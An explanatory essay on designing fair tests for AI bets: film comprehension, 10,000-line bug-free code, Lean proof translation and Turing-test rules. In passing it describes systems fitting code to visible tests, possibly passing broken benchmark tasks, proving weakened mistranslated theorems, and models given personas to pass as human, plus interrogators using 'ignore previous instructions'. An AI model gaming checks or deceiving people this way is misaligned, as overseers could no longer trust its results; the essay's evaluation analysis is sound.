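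Finding the relevant scene seems to be a large part of the difficulty. On a subset of statements about single scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.4% when given frames from the whole film and 74.0% when given frames from the relevant scene. This suggests that a harness that searches the film could help a lot. But a poor one can lower scores. When Bamman and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash retrieve individual frames or written descriptions of clips, its score fell to about 30%, half its score when it processed the whole film with sound.

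The open-question results are harder to interpret because nobody gave the questions to people. Even with the full screenplay, the best model Shaar and colleagues tested included only 51% of the required claims. That might show poor comprehension, but a person who gives a short, correct answer would also leave claims out. In the study by Jain and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read another model's descriptions of the films instead of watching them, and an earlier Claude model wrote the questions and marked the answers. We can't tell how a score of 62 on such a test compares with an ordinary viewer's, which could be 50 or 90.

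### How to score well without watching

Models can answer many video questions without seeing the video. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks and withheld the videos. On Video-MME, GPT-5 answered 48.2% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%, when guessing would yield 25%. One question asks how a cookie changes after somebody decorates it, and "more colorful" is the obvious answer. Others need only general knowledge, such as what a person descending a cliff holds for support. Models also ruled out implausible options or assumed a typical video that happened to match the real one. Newer models are better at all of this, so scores may rise with little improvement in how well models understand video. *WeMM-Video* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash at 86.4 on Video-MME but 55.6 on its successor, *Video-MME-v2*, whose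 designers removed questions that a model could answer from text alone.

Open questions don't list possible answers, but they still contain clues. A question like "Why does Anna forgive her brother?" reveals that she forgives him. Question writers should therefore try their questions on a system that hasn't seen the film and drop any it answers correctly.

A model may also know a film's plot without having watched it. Given only a film's title and year, three leading models correctly answered 39% to 41% of the 779 original questions from Bamman and colleagues, who discarded 151 of them to bring that down to chance. Zaranis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.4% from the title and year, but only 27.9% from a Wikipedia synopsis. They concluded that such a condensed account gives a model little useful information for judging their statements. A synopsis or a careless review could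 still help with the bet's own sample questions, since it would reveal the answer to "What was the plot twist?"

Using new films reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *ECP-Bench* (2026), a test of knowledge about entertainment, GPT-5.5 matched films to their studios 71.6% of the time when they were released before December 2023, and 56.0% of the time when they were from 2026, after its training data ended. A system can infer a good deal from a title, a cast or an earlier film in the series, so original stories are better test material than sequels and adaptations. The system should also have no internet access during the test.

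In some tests, models can earn most of their score from subtitles alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.9% with only subtitles and 63.8% with the pictures added, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 48.1% with only subtitles and 61.1% with the full video. It is fair for models to use dialogue, because viewers hear it too. But a test made mostly of questions about dialogue measures reading, so a fixed share of the questions should depend on something nobody says aloud.

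A blank video is a useful control. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes models that did not detect that a video was blank and mostly gave whatever answer sounded plausible. If a system confidently explains a character's motives when shown only black frames, it is guessing, and its answers about the real film deserve less trust.

### A test with 12 films

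Suppose the parties choose 12 mainstream films as they reach cinemas, including several comedies. For each film, people who have seen it write 25 open questions and list the points a good answer needs, making 300 questions in total. Five ordinary viewers and the system then watch each film and answer its questions. The parties must decide whether to allow rewatching scenes, and apply the same rule to the viewers and the system. They also need a rule for refusals. When *REFRAMED* (2026) tested Gemini on describing films for blind audiences, safety filters blocked the whole of *Charlie St. Cloud*. The parties could count a blocked film as a failure or replace it, but they should choose before they know which films are blocked.

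With six answers to each question, there are 1,800 answers to mark. Three markers who know the films read all of them in random order, without knowing which came from the system. At a minute per answer, this takes each marker 30 hours. A word limit and uniform formatting help to disguise the system's style. Afterwards, the markers should guess which answers were the system's. If they guess much better than chance, the marking wasn't blind.

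The parties also need to know whether the markers are applying the same standard. One measure is the share of answers on which they agree. In *AskStream* (2026), a study of AI systems that watch live video, two people agreed on 95% to 97% of their judgements about 300 sampled responses, and a third person settled the rest. A high rate of agreement can mislead when nearly every answer is good, because two careless markers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time.

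Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two markers each accept 270 of 300 answers. They both accept 255, both reject 15, and disagree about the other 30, so they agree on 90% of answers. Two markers who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The markers both reject only 15 of the 45 answers that at least one of them rejects.

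Shaar and colleagues had this problem when two people checked a sample of their questions. The two agreed on 81% to 97% of judgements, depending on the criterion, but their agreement was limited once the researchers allowed for chance. With three markers, the parties can average kappa over the three pairs or use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for any number of markers. Researchers often treat a score of 0.8 on either measure as good. If a trial run on an older film falls well short of that, the parties should rewrite the marking guide before the real test.

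Suppose the viewers average 84% and the system scores 80%. The margin of error on the system's score would be about 4.5 points either way if the 300 questions were independent, but a system that confuses two characters will get several questions about the same film wrong. If *m* is the number of questions per film and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same film, 300 questions give only as much information as 300 / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 25 questions per film and a correlation of 0.1, that is 88, and the margin grows to about 8 points. The test couldn't distinguish this system from the average viewer. Using thirty films with ten questions each would reduce the margin to about 6 points while keeping the total at 300 questions. The parties should also agree in advance how far below the viewers a system may score and still pass.

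The summaries are a weaker test because there are only 12 of them. If none contains an invention, the formula for a run of successes gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of invention of 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. A system that makes something up in one summary out of five would still produce 12 clean ones about 7% of the time. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 films, all with clean summaries.

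Whether 22% is too high depends on the standard. The bet forbids "making up anything that didn't actually happen", which seems to require perfection, but Marcus and Brundage list the task among those "one might expect of ordinary adults", and ordinary adults misremember films. If a typical viewer gets something wrong in one summary out of ten, the chance of 12 clean summaries is 0.9^12, or 28%, so most viewers would fail a test that allowed no inventions. The bet is better read as requiring the system to make things up no more often than human viewers do, with the same markers checking both sets of summaries. A system with one invention in 12 summaries would then be about as reliable as those viewers, though it would fail if the standard were perfection.

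## Testing whether a system writes bug-free code

The code task is worded more strictly than the film task, in which a fair judge can let a system make as many mistakes as an ordinary viewer does. Marcus and Brundage want a system that can "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", either from a description in ordinary language or by interacting with a user who isn't an expert. Gluing existing libraries together doesn't count. They class this as work for human experts, but professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, so the task, taken literally, requires a system to do better than the people it is supposed to match.

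### What the wording requires

The word "reliably" means that a judge has to count whole programs. By the formula for a run of successes, it takes 59 programs without a known bug to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 5%. Two large AI rewrites in 2026 cost roughly 15 and 21 cents of computing per line. At those prices, writing 59 programs of 10,000 lines each would cost about $90,000 to $125,000, though new software may cost more than a rewrite. Checking the programs would cost more than writing them, because a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour would need about 74 working weeks to read them all once.

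A system can easily reach 10,000 lines by padding its code, and one that solves the problem neatly in 6,000 lines would fail for being too short. It would be better to pick jobs that took competent programmers more than 10,000 lines and ignore the length of the system's answer.

The rule about libraries should also be interpreted sensibly, because almost all modern software relies on them. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, contains Apple's JavaScript engine and the SQLite database, but building it took much more than combining existing libraries. The parties could list the libraries a system may use and count only the code written for the job.

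The "or" in the task matters because it lets Brundage's side choose the system's starting point. A natural-language specification could be a 300-page document written by a team of engineers, which is very different from a chat with a shopkeeper.

### Why testing can't show that code is bug-free

A program is bug-free if it does the right thing on every possible input. A single wrong result shows that a program has a bug, but correct results prove that it has none only if the tests cover every input, which is almost never possible. Even a simple function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all.

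Compilers, which translate code into processor instructions, show how much ordinary tests miss. Developers test them heavily because so much software depends on them. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. Each program had only one correct result, so if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

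Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. The test suite for GCC, one of the main C compilers, already ran about 75% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 programs generated by Csmith raised coverage by less than half a percentage point. Csmith still found 79 bugs in GCC. Most of them were probably in lines that the existing tests had run, but with inputs that didn't trigger the bugs.

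Passing even a very large number of tests is evidence only about tests of that kind. Later versions of the compilers GCC and Clang compiled a million programs generated by Csmith without a detectable mistake, which puts their failure rate on such programs below about three in a million. But a different generator has found simple arithmetic errors in both compilers, using expressions that Csmith can't generate.

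Compilers can be checked against a written standard, but most programs don't have one. A bug is a departure from what somebody wanted, so the judge has to know what that person wanted. Suppose the owner of a yoga studio asks for a booking system and says that customers may cancel up to 24 hours before a class. If the clocks go back the night before a 10 a.m. Sunday class, exactly 24 hours before the class is 11 a.m. on Saturday, but most customers would assume the deadline is 10 a.m. The owner has never thought about this, but the program has to apply one deadline or the other. A booking system of 10,000 lines probably contains hundreds of such choices, and a non-expert can't specify them all because they don't know the choices exist.

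Some faults are bugs whatever the owner said, such as a crash, a lost booking or a security hole that lets strangers read customers' details. A judge could count other behaviour as a bug if it contradicts something the user said, or if the user objects to it and most of a small group of similar users agree. The group is needed because one person can change their mind afterwards, and may have friends with money on the result. The system should also be free to ask the owner questions, such as how to handle the clocks, so that it has a written answer to follow.

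### Four standards a judge could use

| Standard | What the system has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Pass tests it has never seen | The tests can be wrong, or miss bugs |
| Acceptance by maintainers | Satisfy the people who look after the software | They reject working code for its style and accept code with bugs |
| Defect rate | Have no more bugs than professionals' programs for the same job | It is expensive, and counts only the bugs somebody finds |
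| Formal proof | Supply a computer-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification | The specification can be wrong or incomplete |

Evaluators have to hide tests from a system because it can fit its code to the tests it sees. A mostly automatic tool translated six interpreters, each of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, from C into Rust. All six translations passed every test supplied with the job, but they passed between 62% and 92% of separate tests that the tool had never seen.

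Hidden tests can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, has a model repair real open-source software and then runs tests on the result. Epoch AI, a research group, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. OpenAI nevertheless came to think that design faults and contamination had made the scores meaningless, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

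The audit began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. Experienced software engineers, five per task, marked 249 as broken. Some tests failed correct code because they required details missing from the instructions, while others passed incomplete code because they checked too little. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This suggests that AI checkers may miss weak tests, which let bugs through.

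The best models had reached 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Passing a broken task may mean that the fix was incomplete, or that the model guessed or remembered a requirement nobody had given it.

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a piece of software, notice things that tests don't. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This figure is adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that had gone into the same projects.

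Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which aren't bugs. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would. The result is therefore better evidence against trusting test scores than evidence about what a model could do with feedback. The models tested are also old by now.

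Evidence from daily work looks better for AI. In May 2025 Microsoft began an experiment with GitHub's coding agent on the core of .NET, a software platform with millions of lines of code. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the agent proposed 878 changes in ten months and the maintainers accepted 535 (61%). The team's own success rate of 67.9% apparently leaves out proposals that were still open. Success rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team wrote proper setup instructions, so a judge who uses this standard has to settle the instructions beforehand. Nearly two-thirds of the lines the agent added were tests. With the same mix, a submission of 10,000 lines would contain only about 3,400 lines of code other than tests.

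Acceptance by maintainers is a poor guide to whether code is free of bugs. The maintainers of GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang, had accepted the code containing all 281 bugs that Csmith found in those two compilers.

Since the task is meant to require expert ability, the fairest way to interpret it seems to be as a comparison between the AI system's defect rate and that of professional programmers. A professional team and the system would each build the same programs for the same non-expert clients, and testers would try to break both versions without knowing which was which. Hiring the professionals is expensive. It would be cheaper to use private software that a company has already commissioned as the professional version, provided that the code and its description never appeared online.

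Testers won't find every bug, but two independent teams can estimate how many they missed. If one team finds *a* bugs, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *c*

Ecologists use the same method to count fish. If the teams find 12 and 10 bugs, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy bugs, which inflates the overlap, *c*, and lowers the estimate. Reporting this estimate is still more honest than reporting that 16 bugs were found and fixed.

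### What a proof removes and what it leaves

Formal proof is the only one of these standards that covers every input. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved, with a computer checking each step, that most of its translation preserves the meaning of the original program. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert extensively, so it is fairly good evidence of how reliable such a proof is.

Csmith, a testing tool, found no errors in the middle part of the CompCert compiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster, but it found bugs in that part of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no errors that produced wrong code, despite about six years of processor time spent looking.

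Earlier versions of CompCert had bugs. Six were in the part that reads the C code, which the proof didn't cover. One made the compiler wrongly evaluate whether −1 is at most 1. Another fault was in the proof's assumptions. The formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that didn't fit. The proof was valid, but for a processor slightly different from the real one. The assembler, a separate program, caught the mistake.

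CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof to more of the part of the compiler that reads the code. Users still have to trust the descriptions of C and the processor, whatever remains unproved, and the program that checks the proof, but that is much less than trusting a whole compiler.

Proof is harder to apply to the bet. CompCert has a definite purpose, preserving the meaning of C programs, and experts could write that down. The owner of the yoga studio can't write or read a formal specification. An AI system could write one and explain it in plain language, and a proof that the program meets it would then rule out a large class of errors. But if the specification had the cancellation rule wrong, a program proved to match it would have the same error.

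### The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot

AI agents produced far more than 10,000 lines of working code in several projects in 2026. The best documented is the rewrite of Bun from Zig, in which it had 535,496 lines, into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once for 11 days, some writing code and others looking for errors in it. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for its owner, Anthropic, guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

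The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform. On one platform, the tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Anthropic put the new version into its own coding tool on 17 June, and Willison (2026) reports that hardly anyone noticed.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Zig runs an "assert" check in every build, but Rust leaves the version Claude used out of the build that users receive. One such check also performed a step that a feature needed, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. The rewrite also copied an old off-by-one error and made it possible to trigger.

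The new version has about 780,000 lines, so 19 bugs is one in every 41,000. If the bugs were spread evenly, a program of 10,000 lines would have about a 78% chance of containing none. That is impressive but falls short of "reliably", and the count includes only bugs found by July. The old version had more known bugs, since version 1.4.0 fixes 128 that were present in the last Zig release, or about 2.4 for every 10,000 old lines. The comparison is unfair to the old code, which had years of heavy use to reveal its faults, but it suggests that established software wouldn't meet a standard of zero bugs either.

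GitHub's engineers similarly moved the software that runs the Copilot agent to Rust, producing over 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, judged that a rewrite this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. GitHub publicly credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, since Toub led the work while teammates built connecting software and reviewed the changes. He also notes that no human read all of the new code. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the migration involved 128 separate changes. That averages over 6,000 lines per change, more than most people can review carefully in one sitting.

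Neither project settles whether an AI system can do the bet's task, mainly because both started with a working program. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) points out that the old program acts as a specification, so an agent can check its work against it, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. An agent writing new software has no old program to check against. Both projects also had an expert in charge. Sumner spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern, then watched the agents and changed their instructions when they went wrong, which a non-expert couldn't have done.

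An OpenAI project comes closer in one respect, because its agents built a product from an empty repository, with no earlier human code to copy. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code. But three engineers directed the agents through some 1,500 changes.

A generous judge might combine these cases and conclude that a system could do the task if someone tried, which is what the bet means by "can". The objection is that none of the cases includes a non-expert user, and working out what such a user wants is a large part of the difficulty. Rather than argue about this, someone could test it by having 20 people who can't code each ask a system for a 10,000-line program. At Bun's rate, the computing would cost perhaps $40,000 in total, far below the bet's guide of $1 million.

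### Translating proofs for a computer to check

In the bet's mathematics task, a program does most of the judging. In Lean, the best-known program of this kind, an author writes every definition, statement and step in a formal language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean issues a warning but continues checking, so a tester has to check that no gaps or extra assumptions remain.

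The rule of 20 correct translations out of 20 can let through a system with a failure rate of about 14%, and it is also hard on good systems. One that fails on 5% of papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few failures separates good systems from mediocre ones much better:

| True failure rate | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 95 out of 100 |
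|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | over 99% |
| 5% | 36% | 62% |
| 14% | 5% | under 1% |

It would be impractical for mathematicians to check every line of a hundred papers, but Lean can check the steps with very little effort. The parties could still adopt something like this, and the judges, who have "final discretion" over the task, could pass a system that managed 19.

AI systems have already handled much larger proofs than the test is likely to include. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs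 to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, completed the computer-checked version in 24 days.

These results make it hard to argue that the task is too long or too difficult for AI systems. But they don't cover a run of 20 papers, and the companies chose the theorems themselves. The judges would also want to know how much effort such a project takes, because the bet's guide allows only ten person-weeks per task. Brundage's side could probably produce convincing evidence more easily for this task than for any of the other nine, by letting the judges pick 20 papers and running a system on them.

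The judges would need a rule for papers that contain mistakes. Axiom Math's agents found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. A faithful translation of a wrong step won't pass the checker, so a system has to repair the step or report it. Repairing it should count as success, since that is what a good mathematician would do. If the theorem itself is false, the judges should replace the paper. They should also decide whether a system may prove the theorem in its own way. Lean would accept that, but the task is to "convert" the paper's proof, and a new proof is arguably a different achievement.

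Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the paper's theorem means. A system can mistranslate the theorem into a weaker statement and then give a valid proof of that statement. If it adds two conditions that can never both hold, the statement applies to nothing and is trivial to prove. Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. For whole numbers from zero upwards, it defines 2 − 3 as 0, and in its standard library 1 divided by 0 is 0.

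Some theorems are harder than others to compare with their formal versions. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. The formal version is about as short, and anyone who learns a little notation can compare the two. The classification of finite simple groups names 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and each needs a definition. If one of those definitions contained an error, a correct proof would establish a slightly different theorem.

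The mathematicians on a panel therefore have to read the statements and every definition they depend on, but can leave the proofs to Lean. One good check is to have a specialist who hasn't seen the paper put the formal statement into ordinary mathematical language, and a second specialist compare the result with the original theorem. The system could also prove some simple facts about its new definitions, for instance that a group it has defined has the known number of elements. The panel could avoid the problem by writing the formal statements itself and asking the system only for proofs, but that would remove part of the translation the bet is meant to test.

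## Tests fixed years in advance: the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and Metaculus's general-AI question

Marcus and Brundage left most of their procedure to their judges, whereas Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil wrote theirs in advance for their 2002 bet on the Turing test. Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that no machine would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil, an inventor, bet that one would. Their rules cover who judges, how long the interviews last and what counts as a pass. Metaculus later took a similar approach to general intelligence, asking when a single AI system would pass four specific tests.

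Fixing a test in advance stops either side from changing the standard as the result gets close. But someone still has to run the test, and parts of it can become outdated in the meantime.

### The rules of the bet

The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

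Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, didn't specify how long the questioning should last or how skilled the judges should be. The bet's rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), settle these matters in six steps:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat on a committee of three, or name someone to sit for them. Those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks someone who holds a "middle ground" position. It also fills the seat of either man if he is unavailable, with a person who represents his views.
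2. Kurzweil, a committee member or the foundation calls a test session and provides one computer. Except for the final session in 2029, a person who calls a session must find the money for it.
3. The committee chooses three judges and three human competitors, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation.
4. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. The candidates may invent their life stories.
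5. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, then ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).
6. The session repeats this trial until there have been at least three.

The computer passes only if at least two of the three judges call it human and its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

The second condition matters because a generous judge can call all four candidates human. Suppose the judges return this scorecard:

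| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | human, 2 | human, 1 | machine, 1 | 1 |
| Person A | human, 3 | human, 4 | human, 2 | 3 |
| Person B | human, 4 | human, 2 | human, 3 | 3 |
| Person C | human, 1 | human, 3 | human, 4 | 3 |

The computer deceived two judges, so it meets the first condition. But its median rank is below everyone else's, so it fails the test. Suspicious judges could produce the opposite result. If two judges label the computer and two of the people as machines, but rank the computer as the most human of those three, it does well in the ranking and still fails the first condition.

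Even a perfect imitator could easily fail. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so they rank the candidates at random, and each judge calls only the lowest-ranked one a machine. The computer's median rank is then 3 or 4 half the time, and in those cases it always passes. Its median rank is 2 about 34% of the time, and it passes in about 18% of those cases. If its median rank is 1, it always fails. Its chance of passing a trial is therefore 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.18, or about 56%.

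The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If the trials are independent, a perfect imitator has a 92% chance of passing at least one of three, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee writes the detailed procedure for each session, so it could set this number. It should do so before the first interview, because afterwards everyone will know which choice helps which side.

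One definition is also out of date. It requires the judges and competitors to be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether by an implant or by "the use of an external computer". In 2002 that probably seemed to exclude only cyborgs, but taken literally it might now exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot at work. The sensible interpretation is that nobody may get help from AI during the interviews. Kurzweil and Kapor can amend the rules to say this, but they allowed amendments only where a rule is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent.

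Kapor wins unless a computer passes the test before the end of 2029, so he wins if nobody stages it. Kurzweil has the stronger reason to call a session, and the cost shouldn't stop him. Three trials take 72 hours of judges' time and 54 hours of competitors' time. At $100 an hour that comes to $12,600, less than the stake, although preparing the computer would cost extra. However, the foundation may refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one. The rules don't specify who pays for the final session.

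### What shorter Turing tests have found

In June 2026, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two AI models had convinced people they were human. The best evidence for that headline comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose first results appeared in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people, some undergraduates and the rest paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine half the time.

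Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak machine, but they still took it for the human 23% of the time.

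Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, thought the ELIZA result was a sign of a faulty test. They objected that Jones and Bergen had people alternate between interrogating and answering, didn't quiz them on the instructions and paid nothing extra for a correct verdict. In their own experiment, they gave a very small model a human persona. Only 44% of 41 participants recognised it as AI when they chatted with it alone for two minutes and earned a fixed fee. In a five-minute test with a person and the model side by side, a quiz beforehand and a 50-cent bonus, 71% of 31 participants did. The experiment shows that a pass can depend on how the test is set up. But the groups were small and several conditions changed at once, so it doesn't show whether the bonus, the extra time or the comparison made the difference.

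The five-minute limit is another weakness. Jones and Bergen wrote that Turing suggested this length, but *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) says it comes from his prediction about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was instead whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man pretends to be a woman.

Other experiments have given judges more time:

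| Test | Time | Machine | Judges who took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first studies | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | 15 minutes | GPT-5 | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, about five questions | ChatGPT 5.2 | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per candidate | Not chosen | Not held |

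The fall from 73% to 59% doesn't show that the extra ten minutes helped the judges, because the model changed too. LLaMa is a better comparison. Among paid online participants, it won 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the longer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rahimov and colleagues describe a test by Temtsin and colleagues that had no time limit, in which judges recognised GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. That suggests time matters a great deal, but GPT-4 Turbo is an old model.

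The longest recent games were in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models see less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. The researchers counted this as a pass because it did not differ significantly from chance. That criterion is easier to meet in a small study, which is less likely to detect a real difference. With 33 firm verdicts, the margin of error is about 17 points, so judges who could really spot the machine 65% of the time might have produced the same result. The questioning was also less thorough than the length of the games suggests. Judges sent written questions and waited for both answers, and half of them asked five questions or fewer. A typical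 conversation in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had 22 messages, a rate that would produce 176 in a two-hour interview.

The choice of judges could matter as much as the time. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games. Those who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often, though they may have been better interrogators anyway. The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on style, often because they took slang for a sign of a human. The bet's rules allow expert judges but don't require them, so a committee that wanted a hard test could choose judges who know these findings.

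In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor argued that people never put into words much of what they know about human experience, so machines can't learn it from books, and a judge would notice its absence. The evidence so far is mostly against him. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's study, perhaps because people have written so much about love, grief and the weather. Segersven and Henttonen mention a test among rock climbers that gives him some support. The model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and training discipline. A judge in the bet could ask about climbing, but any human competitor who had never climbed would also answer unconvincingly.

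Wellyanto and colleagues tried something harder than the bet requires by building a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with both the system and the real person, and correctly identified the person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is within the range of chance. The rounds lasted at most ten minutes and covered set topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions, so this test doesn't replace a two-hour interview either.

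None of these results can settle the bet, because only a session under the committee's rules counts. But they make Kurzweil's side look stronger, since models that are now old could already pass for people in short conversations. The outcome of a two-hour session with judges who know what to look for is much harder to predict. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

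Kurzweil hasn't tried to take advantage of easier tests. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that after the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, he found the chatbot lacking and predicted a long period of dubious claims. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he stood by his forecast for about 2029.

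### Metaculus's four tests for "weakly general" AI

Metaculus asks when developers will first publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. It defines this as one unified system that can pass four tests, all easy for a typical college-educated person. The passage of time has affected each test differently.

| Test | What the system must do | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest no longer exists |
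| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set of questions about ambiguous pronouns | Questions and answers are online |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Outsiders can't check the training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn a 1984 video game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Developers have little reason to run the test |

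The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which chatbots tried to pass as human. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers awarded smaller prizes each year but never the grand prize for a robust pass, and they ended the contest in 2020. Because the prize is no longer offered, the criterion now depends on what "of the type" means. Descriptions of the old contest also differ. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* describes a panel of expert judges, while Rahimov and colleagues mention complaints about untrained judges who made quick decisions.

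Metaculus's administrators reviewed the contest's transcripts, saw that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the criterion requires an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's studies probably don't meet this standard, since their judges were ordinary people and only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning. The ruling makes the criterion clearer, but it came after forecasting had started, so a forecaster who had expected a less demanding test could feel cheated.

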